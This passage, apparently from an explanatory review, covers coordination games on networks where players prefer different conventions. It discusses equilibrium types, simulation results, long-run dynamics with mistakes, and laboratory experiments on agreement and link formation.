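extra neighbours who always choose A. With eight real neighbours and r = 1.5, that makes two. Ann then keeps A if at least five of her ten neighbours choose it, which again means three real ones.

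### Four types of equilibrium

Hernández and colleagues classify equilibria in two ways. An equilibrium is specialised if everyone makes the same choice and hybrid if some players make each choice. It is satisfactory if everyone makes the choice they like and frustrated if at least one player doesn't.

| | Satisfactory | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Everyone likes the same choice and makes it | Everyone makes the same choice, though some dislike it |
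| Hybrid | Both choices survive, and everyone makes the one they like | Both choices survive, but some players make the one they dislike |

If players prefer different conventions, they cannot all make the same choice and all get the one they prefer, so a satisfactory specialised equilibrium is impossible. A frustrated specialised equilibrium, in which everyone makes the same choice but some prefer the other, always exists if every player has at least one neighbour, because nobody wants to be the only one making a different choice.

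The two groups of four from the beginning illustrate the others. Each player has three neighbours in their own group and one in the other, so a player needs at least two neighbours making the choice they like in order to keep it. If the first group likes A and the second likes B, everyone can make the choice they like, which gives a satisfactory hybrid. If one member of the first group likes B instead, only one of her neighbours likes B too. She chooses A with the rest of her group, and the hybrid becomes frustrated.

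Some networks allow no hybrids. On a star, each outer player has only the central player as a neighbour and always matches that player's choice.

### Which hybrids survive on a dense network?

On a complete graph, everyone sees nearly the same mix of choices. Suppose all N players make the choice they like, and n of them like B. Each B-player has n − 1 neighbours on B out of N − 1, so the threshold formula requires

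n ≥ (N + 1)/(r + 1).

The same must be true of the players who like A. In a large population, the satisfactory hybrid is therefore an equilibrium if the share of players with each preference is at least 1/(r + 1):

| Reward ratio (r) | Smallest minority that can hold out |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 1.8 | 36% |
| close to 2 | 33% |

If everyone starts with the choice they prefer, a small minority switches to the majority's choice, but a larger one does not, however many links we add. The starting point still matters, because a population that starts with nearly everyone on A stays there even if most people prefer B.

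Hernández and colleagues write that complete networks can also have frustrated hybrids, but their own thresholds rule this out. If two players both prefer A and only one chooses it, the other has one more neighbour choosing A than the first does, and so a stronger reason to choose A. All players with the same preference must therefore make the same choice, and the two groups can't both choose the option they dislike.

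Members of real minorities often have a larger share of neighbours from their own group than they would on a complete graph. A minority of 10% can keep its choice at r = 1.5 if at least 40% of each member's neighbours share it. *Equilibrium characterization of networks under conflicting preferences* (Hernández, Martínez-Cánovas and colleagues, 2017) therefore examines how integrated the network is, as well as the strength of preferences and the intensity of conflict.

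### Is it better to agree?

When players' preferences are opposed, no convention is best for everyone, but a shared convention can still give everyone a higher payoff than a split. Take 100 players, all linked to one another, with half liking each choice and r = 1.5. In the satisfactory hybrid, where all players make the choice they like, each gets 1.5 × 50 = 75. If everyone chose A, those who like A would get 150 and those who like B would get 100.

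Everyone would gain if all players agreed on A or if all agreed on B, but a B-player who switched alone would earn 51 instead of 75. The hybrid is therefore a coordination failure, although nobody in it is frustrated. On a large complete graph, the majority's convention always gives the minority a higher payoff than the hybrid does. For r below about 1.62, even the minority's convention gives everyone a higher payoff than any hybrid that can persist on such a graph. In such cases, the aim becomes to reach any common convention rather than the better one.

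This is less true when the two sides have little contact. In the two groups of four, with r = 1.5, each player earns 6 in the satisfactory hybrid. If everyone chose A, each player in the first group would earn 7.5, and each player in the second only 5. The total would be slightly higher, at 50 against 48, but the second group would have good reason to refuse. When r is above 5/3, the hybrid also has the higher total.

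The number of frustrated players is a poor measure of how well a population is doing because it includes everyone who makes a choice they dislike but leaves out the payoff those players get from matching others.

### What the simulations found under best response

In *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences*, Mazzoli and Sánchez (2017) simulated the model with 100 and 1,000 players. They used random graphs with average degrees of 5, 9 and 15, and a scale-free network in which each new player links to three existing ones. They varied the two rewards and the share of players who preferred each choice, and averaged their best-response results over 20 or 50 runs.

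More links made specialised equilibria more common and hybrid ones rarer, while a higher reward ratio, r, had the opposite effect. When 60% of players preferred one choice and r was close to 1, everyone ended up on that choice. When r was close to 2, a substantial part of the other 40% kept the choice they preferred.

Frustration showed the opposite pattern to hybrids. At r close to 1, the share of frustrated players rose roughly in line with the size of the minority, up to an even split, because nearly the whole minority switched to the majority's convention. At r close to 2, the share was much lower, especially on sparse graphs, where fewer neighbours could push a player into switching.

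The next table suggests why links have this effect. It gives the fraction of the minority who would want to keep their choice if everyone started with the choice they like and had the same number of randomly chosen neighbours.

| Links per player | Minority of 40%, r close to 1 | Minority of 40%, r close to 2 | Minority of 20%, r close to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 66% | 26% |
| 9 | 27% | 77% | 26% |
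| 15 | 21% | 78% | 16% |
| 99 | 2% | 93% | 0.1% |

When players have few links, some members of a small minority happen to have enough like-minded neighbours to keep their preferred convention. This stops happening as players gain links, because each neighbourhood then resembles the whole population. For the same reason, a minority above the limit of 1/(r + 1) can keep its convention when players have many links, as the middle column shows. More links therefore favour specialised equilibria for most mixes of preferences, but not when preferences are evenly split and r is large.

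With 1,000 players, hybrids became rarer still and frustration increased. Hybrids survived mainly on the random graphs with average degree 5 and on the scale-free network, although Mazzoli and Sánchez say that a sizeable range of preference mixes allowed them. Their plots show averages over runs, so when preferences were split almost evenly, an average of 50% on A could mean that both choices survived, or that some runs ended with everyone on A and others with everyone on B.

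The scale-free network gave much the same results as the random graph with average degree 5. Mazzoli and Sánchez attribute this to the large majority of players who have few links. Each of these players counts a hub as only one neighbour, so the hub has little influence on their choices under best response.

Mazzoli and Sánchez suggest that the range of hybrids may vanish in very large or fully connected populations. This holds only as r approaches 1, because a fully connected population of any size can remain split when each side has more than about 1/(r + 1) of the players. When r is close to 2, that share is only about a third. In *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, Neary and Newton (2017) find that on one class of large graphs, players with opposed preferences nearly always make different choices, even when players make rare mistakes.

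### Do more links between communities produce agreement?

Mazzoli and Sánchez propose more contact between communities to help people reach consensus. If we add all the missing links between the two groups of four, each player has three neighbours in their own group and four in the other.

At r = 1.2, a player earns 4.8 by keeping their preferred choice and 5 by switching. As soon as one player switches, the rest of that player's group want to follow. All eight end up on the same choice, and who moves first determines which choice that is.

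At r = 1.5, keeping the liked choice earns 6 and switching still earns 5, so nobody switches. But if everyone chose A, each member of the second group would now earn 8, up from 5 before the extra links were added. The links have removed the group's reason to refuse the A-convention, but its members won't reach it through individual best responses. They would have to switch together, or r would have to fall below 1.25.

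Mazzoli and Sánchez also propose lowering r by making the disliked choice more valuable. People then give up their preferred choice more readily and lose less when they do.

### Why imitators pay less attention to preferences

Imitators compare their earnings with a neighbour's, even if the neighbour prefers a different choice. Suppose 100 players are all linked to one another, 60 prefer A, 40 prefer B, and r is 1.9. If everyone plays their preferred choice, A-players earn 1.9 × 60 = 114 and B-players earn 1.9 × 40 = 76. Best responders would not switch, because 40 is above the 35 needed to sustain B. Under proportional imitation, B-players copy A-players until everyone plays A.

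A B-player who copies early regrets it at first, because he gets a payoff of only 61 from a choice he dislikes. His payoff rises to 100 once everyone has switched. Imitation again leads to a change that benefits players only if many of them make it.

The reward ratio doesn't affect which side earns more in this example, because it multiplies both payoffs. This is probably why it had no effect in Mazzoli and Sánchez's simulations of proportional imitation, averaged over 10 runs, on how abruptly the population went from one convention to the other as the mix of preferences changed. The change was smoother on networks with fewer links.

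Hybrids appeared on random graphs only when preferences were close to evenly split, but on the scale-free network they appeared for almost every combination of rewards and preferences. Imitators in the baseline game also ended in mixed states on scale-free networks, so opposed preferences may not be the main reason for the hybrids there.

When r = 1 and preferences were evenly split, half the players ended up frustrated on every network. Liking a choice adds nothing to its payoff when r = 1, so players are as likely to end up with the choice they dislike as the one they like.

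### When players can't see their neighbours' choices

Mazzoli and Sánchez also simulated best responders who knew their own preference, how many neighbours they had and how common each preference was in the population, but not what their neighbours liked or chose. These players couldn't imitate anyone, because they didn't know what others earned.

Such a player has to assume that their neighbours resemble the whole population, so the theory gives the same limits as on a large complete graph. If the share of players who prefer A is between 1/(r + 1) and r/(r + 1), everyone chooses the convention they prefer, however many links they have.

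Outside this range, the number of neighbours matters. Suppose 70% of players like A, r is 1.8, and a player who likes B expects everyone else to make the choice they like. With k neighbours, the player expects to earn 1.8(1 + 0.3k) from choosing B and 1 + 0.7k from choosing A. B is at least as good as A with up to five neighbours, and A is better with more, because the reward a player gets just for making the liked choice matters less as the number of neighbours grows.

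In the simulations at r = 2, full satisfaction occurred when between about 40% and 60% of players preferred A. The theory predicts a range of 33% to 67%, which Mazzoli and Sánchez consider qualitatively correct but perhaps not exact. Full satisfaction never occurred when 30% preferred A, which is below the predicted minimum for every r in the model.

When players could see their neighbours' choices and both preferences were present, the simulations never reached a fully satisfactory outcome. On a random graph, at least one player nearly always has too few neighbours who share their preference. Even when preferences are evenly split, each player has 15 links and r = 1.9, about six players in 100 have fewer than the five like-minded neighbours they need for their preferred choice to earn more. A player with only four earns 9.5 from the preferred choice and would earn 12 from the other. Players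 who can't see their neighbours' choices keep their preferred choice, so some of the extra satisfaction comes from not knowing that they could earn more.

Another kind of limited information favours agreement. Cao and colleagues consider players who see each neighbour's choice with a probability below 1. In any equilibrium, all the players who want to match make the same choice. If they were split between the two choices, some would eventually see mostly neighbours who had chosen differently and would switch.

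### How this differs from the baseline

In the baseline game, more links and a larger incentive favour full cooperation. When preferences differ, more links still tend to produce agreement, but a larger reward ratio hinders it.

| | Baseline | Opposed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours needed | c/α, to cooperate | (k + 1 − r)/(r + 1), to keep the liked choice |
| Effect of a larger α or r | Easier to join the common choice | Easier to hold out against it |
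| Neighbour who chooses differently | Takes nothing away | Makes the other choice more attractive |
| Share of neighbours needed as links increase | Falls towards zero | Approaches 1/(r + 1) |
| Full agreement | The best equilibrium for everyone, where it exists | Better for those who like the shared choice |

Mazzoli and Sánchez describe connectivity as a catalyst for specialised equilibria in both models, though the reasons differ. When preferences are opposed, there is no fixed cost to spread over more links. Extra links mostly make it less likely that members of a minority will have like-minded neighbours around them.

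Mazzoli and Sánchez also write that their model becomes the earlier homogeneous one when all players have the same preference, but the payoffs still differ. If everyone prefers A, a player with k neighbours, m of whom choose A, earns r(1 + m) by choosing A and 1 + k − m by choosing B. In the earlier model, a cooperator earns αm − c and a non-cooperator earns nothing, even if none of its neighbours cooperate either.

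With identical preferences, a player needs at most half of their neighbours to choose A before choosing it too, so the A-convention is both Pareto-dominant and risk-dominant. A large, well-connected population that starts with half its players on A will reach the A-convention for any r above 1, but in the baseline the same starting share leads to universal non-cooperation if the incentive is too small. Best responders behave identically in the two models only in special cases, such as when everyone has k links and c/α equals (k + 1 − r)/(r + 1).

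Mazzoli and Sánchez's comparison with the homogeneous case gives no reason to think that opposed preferences help imitators to coordinate. They write in their conclusion that imitation in the homogeneous case always led to the risk-dominant, less beneficial choice, and they contrast this with the agreement reached in their own model. But Cimini and colleagues, whose simulations they are describing, found that imitators on random graphs reached full cooperation once the incentive was large enough. Mazzoli and Sánchez themselves mention full cooperation in the homogeneous model earlier in their paper. The error may come from the abstract of the earlier paper, where Cimini and colleagues write that imitation leads to very unfavourable states without distinguishing between the two games they studied. Imitation did always end with nobody cooperating in the other game, where players gain by acting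 differently from their neighbours.

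## How do populations with opposed preferences behave in the long run and in experiments?

Best responders who prefer different conventions can stay split permanently, even when everyone would earn more by agreeing. Occasional mistakes can end such a split or replace one shared convention with the other. Neary (2012), in *Competing conventions*, studied the long-run effects of such mistakes in a population of two groups with opposite preferences, where everyone interacts with everyone.

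In Neary's Language Game, a player earns a reward for each match on their preferred choice, a smaller reward for each match on the other choice, and nothing for a mismatch. Unlike in the preference model described earlier, players earn nothing for choosing what they prefer unless they match, and one group can have a stronger preference than the other.

The game has three possible equilibria: everyone plays A, everyone plays B, or each group plays its own favourite. The third exists only if the smaller group's preferences are strong enough. Neary finds that each group's size, the strength of its preferences and how quickly it adapts all affect which outcome lasts, although they make no difference in standard models with identical players. A group never does worse by growing relative to the other or by adapting faster.

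*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) gives the long-run predictions for three versions with 20 players each. Each player's payoff is an average over the other 19 players.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who like A | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Their rewards for a match on A and on B | 57, 43 | 58, 42 | 58, 42 |
| Players who like B | 9 | 8 | 5 |
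| Their rewards for a match on B and on A | 67, 33 | 71, 29 | 80, 20 |
| Winner if all mistakes are equally likely | B | A | A |
| Winner if players deviate only towards the choice they like | B | B | B |

In Game 3, if everyone revises their choice in every round, it takes nine mistakes to move the population from B to A. Eight mistakes in one round can get the players who prefer A to switch to it, and one more in a later round gets the other five to switch. Moving from A back to B takes 11 mistakes, so the long run favors A when all mistakes are equally likely.

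Under the logit rule, where mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, we can compare the two conventions using the potential function. Because everyone's two rewards add up to 100, we can multiply each group's size by the gap between its rewards. In Game 3 this gives 15 × 16 = 240 for A and 5 × 60 = 300 for B, so five players with strong preferences outweigh 15 with mild ones. B also wins the other two games. (Lim and Neary list A as the logit winner in Game 2, but 12 × 16 = 192 is less than 8 × 42 = 336, and B wins whether players revise one at a time or all at once.) On other networks each player counts once per link, so a well-connected group has more weight than its size alone would give it.

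In *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, Rozzi lets players pay to learn which group a partner belongs to, so that they can choose differently for each group. If this information costs too much, players never buy it in the long run.

### When can a group hold its choice on its own?

On a network, a split can last if each group has enough links among its own members. Neary and Newton call a set of players autonomous if, roughly, the potential is highest when they all make the choice they prefer, whatever everyone else does. Under the logit rule with rare mistakes, the members of such a set make that choice nearly all the time.

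We can work out when this happens in the Language Game if everyone has the same reward ratio, r. The hardest case for a group that likes A is when all outsiders choose B. If the whole group then moves from B to A, each link inside it raises the potential by r − 1, and each link to an outsider lowers it by 1. A fully linked group can therefore hold A on its own if

(r − 1) × (links inside the group) > links to outsiders.

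Each of the two groups of four from earlier has six links inside it and four to the other group, so r must be above 1.67 for the players to be split most of the time in the long run. At r = 1.5, the split is still an equilibrium, but all eight players spend most of their time agreeing on one choice. At r = 1.8, they spend most of it split. Adding all the missing links between the groups gives each group 16 links to the other and raises the threshold for r to 3.67.

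On a large complete graph, a group can hold out in this way only if its share of the population is above 2/(r + 1), twice the share it needs for the split to be an equilibrium. Both groups can be that large only if r is above 3, so with weaker preferences a fully connected population ends up agreeing.

The opposite happens on Neary and Newton's class of large graphs, where tastes nearly always decide choices, however weak the preferences are. A ring where everyone has two neighbours shows how this can happen. A row of n players who all like A has n − 1 links inside it and only two to outsiders, so at r = 1.5 six players in a row are enough. If half the population likes each choice and tastes are random, a ring of 1,000 people almost certainly contains a row of six who like A and another of six who like B.

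Weaker preferences require longer rows. At r = 1.1 a row needs 22 players, and the ring would need tens of millions of players before it was likely to contain such a row for each choice. The result may therefore have little relevance to populations of ordinary size whose members hardly care which convention they use.

Small groups are much less likely to keep their own convention on a large random graph. If everyone has k links, a small group usually has at most about one internal link per member. Each internal link joins two members, so about k − 2 links per member go outside the group. The group can then keep its convention only if r is above k − 1, which means r must be above 2 even when everyone has just three links. Extra links within a group therefore help it keep its own convention, while extra links between groups favour agreement.

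Newton and Sercombe (2020), in *Agency, potential and contagion*, also relate the potential to how close-knit groups are. They add the possibility that sets of players decide together whether to switch. A divided population may need such a joint decision to reach a convention that gives everyone a higher payoff.

### Do people's mistakes follow their preferences?

Which convention prevails in the long run depends on what kinds of mistakes people make, so Lim and Neary studied these mistakes in an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. They ran four sessions of each of three games, with 20 people and 200 rounds per session. Before each round, participants learned how many people had made each choice in the previous round and what they themselves had earned.

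More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. All four sessions of Game 1 began close to the split, which players who always chose a best response would never have left. At the split, people who liked A earned 30 and people who liked B earned 28, while under either convention they would have earned at least 43 and 33, respectively. In every session of all three games, the population moved between the areas of attraction of different equilibria at least five times, and in one session it did so 27 times.

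The deviations were systematic. People deviated from the best response between 1% and 9% of the time when it was also the choice they liked, depending on the game and the group, and between 13% and 79% of the time when it was the choice they disliked. Those who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for everyone else. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had wanted to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome.

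Neither of the two standard models fits this behaviour. If all mistakes were equally likely, they would not depend on people's tastes, as they do here. Under the logit rule, the chance of a deviation depends on the payoffs of both choices, but Lim and Neary found that it depended only on the payoff of the best response. The results are closer to the model where people deviate only towards the choice they prefer. In these three games, that model favours the smaller group, which has the stronger preferences.

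Deviations also became less common over the 200 rounds. Models with a constant mistake rate may therefore overstate how often an established population changes its convention.

### Consensus when a split pays nothing

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009), 36 students played 81 games on different networks. Each student chose red or blue and could see only their neighbours' current colours. They earned money only if all 36 agreed within a minute. Each student had a preferred colour, which paid them $1.25 rather than $0.75 or, for stronger preferences, $1.50 rather than $0.50. They reached agreement in 55 of the 81 games.

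In 54 of the games, half the students preferred one colour and half preferred the other. The experimenters kept the total number of links at about 101 and varied how many ran between the two groups. When there were twice as many links between groups as within them, the students agreed in 14 of 18 games. When there were at least as many links within groups as between them, they agreed in 17 of 36. The theory also predicts more agreement when more of the links run between groups, although in these games a group gained nothing by holding on to its own colour. Kearns and colleagues think that seeing opposed preferences led students to try their less preferred colour early.

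The strength of preferences mattered too:

| Preferences | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Weak on both sides | 19 of 27 |
| Strong on both sides | 14 of 27 |
| Strong on one side, weak on the other | 22 of 27 |

In the last case, the side with strong preferences got its colour in 18 of the 22 successful games.

In the other 27 games, a minority made up of the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most links preferred one colour, and everyone else preferred the other. The students agreed in 24 of these games, always on the minority's colour. In the simulations by Mazzoli and Sánchez, by contrast, hubs had little influence on best responders. The students could see how many other neighbours each of their neighbours had, and 27 students reported following well-connected neighbours or being more stubborn when they had many links themselves.

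The same 36 people played all 81 games in one session, so these comparisons are less certain than if each game had used different people. The number of links hardly changed, so the comparisons test the arrangement of links rather than their number.

### What happens when people choose their links?

In *Integration and Diversity*, Goyal, Hernández and colleagues (2019) compared a complete network with networks that participants built themselves. Each group of 15 people played for 20 rounds. Eight people liked one choice and seven liked the other. Payoffs followed the preference model, with a reward of 4 for the liked choice and 2 for the other.

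On the complete network, five of six groups adopted the majority's convention. When people could choose their links freely, they formed about 95 of the 105 possible links, but all six groups split, and nearly everyone chose the convention they preferred. Chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two conditions less than 2% of the time.

The missing links explain only part of it. On the complete network, a minority member does best by keeping their preferred choice if at least five of the other six minority members keep it too. On the chosen networks, each minority member lacked about two links to the majority, which lowers this threshold from five to four.

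A bigger difference was in people's first choices. On the complete network, about 60% of the minority started with the choice they preferred, too few to make holding out worthwhile. When people chose their own links, about 90% did so, which was usually enough. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people used links to settle a complicated coordination problem quickly. By leaving out a few links to the majority, the minority may have shown clearly enough that they meant to keep their own choice.

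Members of the minority who held out each earned 28 per round in a full split, slightly less than the 30 they would have earned under the majority's convention. Over the whole experiment, the minority's average earnings did not differ significantly between the two settings, because groups on the complete network took longer to settle. The majority lost far more from a split, with each member earning 32 per round instead of 60.

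Goyal and colleagues then changed the cost of links. When each link cost 0.5, people formed about 53 links, nearly all with others who shared their taste. When each link earned them 0.3, they formed nearly twice as many, building almost complete networks. All six groups in each version also split instead of reaching agreement.

A minority of three loses much more by holding out. Ellwardt, Hernández and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict and segregation in networks*, also used groups of 15 whose members chose their links, but each link cost 2 and the groups changed every round. The rewards were 6 for the liked choice and 4 for the other. People made the choice they liked 99.3% of the time, even in groups of 12 against three. With all links inside each group and none between them, the payoffs per round were:

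| Group sizes | Minority member, split | Minority member, majority's convention | Majority member, split | Majority member, own convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 62 |
| 12 and 3 | 14 | 32 | 50 | 62 |

The payoffs listed for a shared convention assume that all 15 people are linked. On that basis, the minority of three earned less than half of what it could have earned by joining the others. Its members proposed an average of 1.2 links to the majority per round, but only 0.14 of these links formed. A majority member who expected a minority member to choose differently had good reason not to pay for the link.

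When Goyal and colleagues tested a majority of 12 and a minority of three with free links, the minority did adopt the majority's convention. Free links may have made it easier to join the larger group, and playing with the same people in every round may have helped the minority see that joining was safe.

Letting people choose their partners has very different effects depending on whether they all want the same outcome. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Riedl and others in which people did, and partner choice led them to the most efficient equilibrium of a game about effort. When preferences were opposed, partner choice led people to a split that paid everyone less than the majority's convention.

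Experiments that compare given with chosen networks, or cheap with costly links, vary more than the number of links, so they can't directly confirm the simulation finding that more links make a single convention more common. They do show that a dense network isn't enough to produce agreement if people build it themselves.

### How the cost of links shapes the network

Orlova (2021), in *Network Games with Heterogeneous Players*, identifies which combinations of networks and choices are stable. In equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their choice or dropping links, and no two people both gain by adding a link between them, even if they change their choices at the same time.

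Suppose each link pays a player 0.7 if the two choices match and 0.3 if they don't, plus 0.1 if the player makes the choice they like. The possible outcomes then depend on what each player pays for a link:

| Cost per link | Networks that can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Everyone linked, with one convention or, if neither group is too large, a split |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | The same, and sometimes two groups with different choices and few or no links between them |
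| 0.4 to 0.7 | Everyone linked with one convention, or two separate groups with different choices |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Only two separate groups, with everyone making the choice they like |
| Above 0.8 | No links |

Irregular networks appear at linking costs between 0.3 and 0.4. At a cost of 0.35, a link to someone who chooses differently earns 0.05 for a satisfied player, who is making the choice they like, but loses 0.05 for a frustrated player, who is making the other choice. Frustrated players therefore link only to others who choose as they do, and can end up with fewer links than the satisfied players around them, although everyone faces the same costs.

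If nobody had a preference, this range of costs would disappear. A player's number of links can therefore be both a cause and a result of the convention they adopt.
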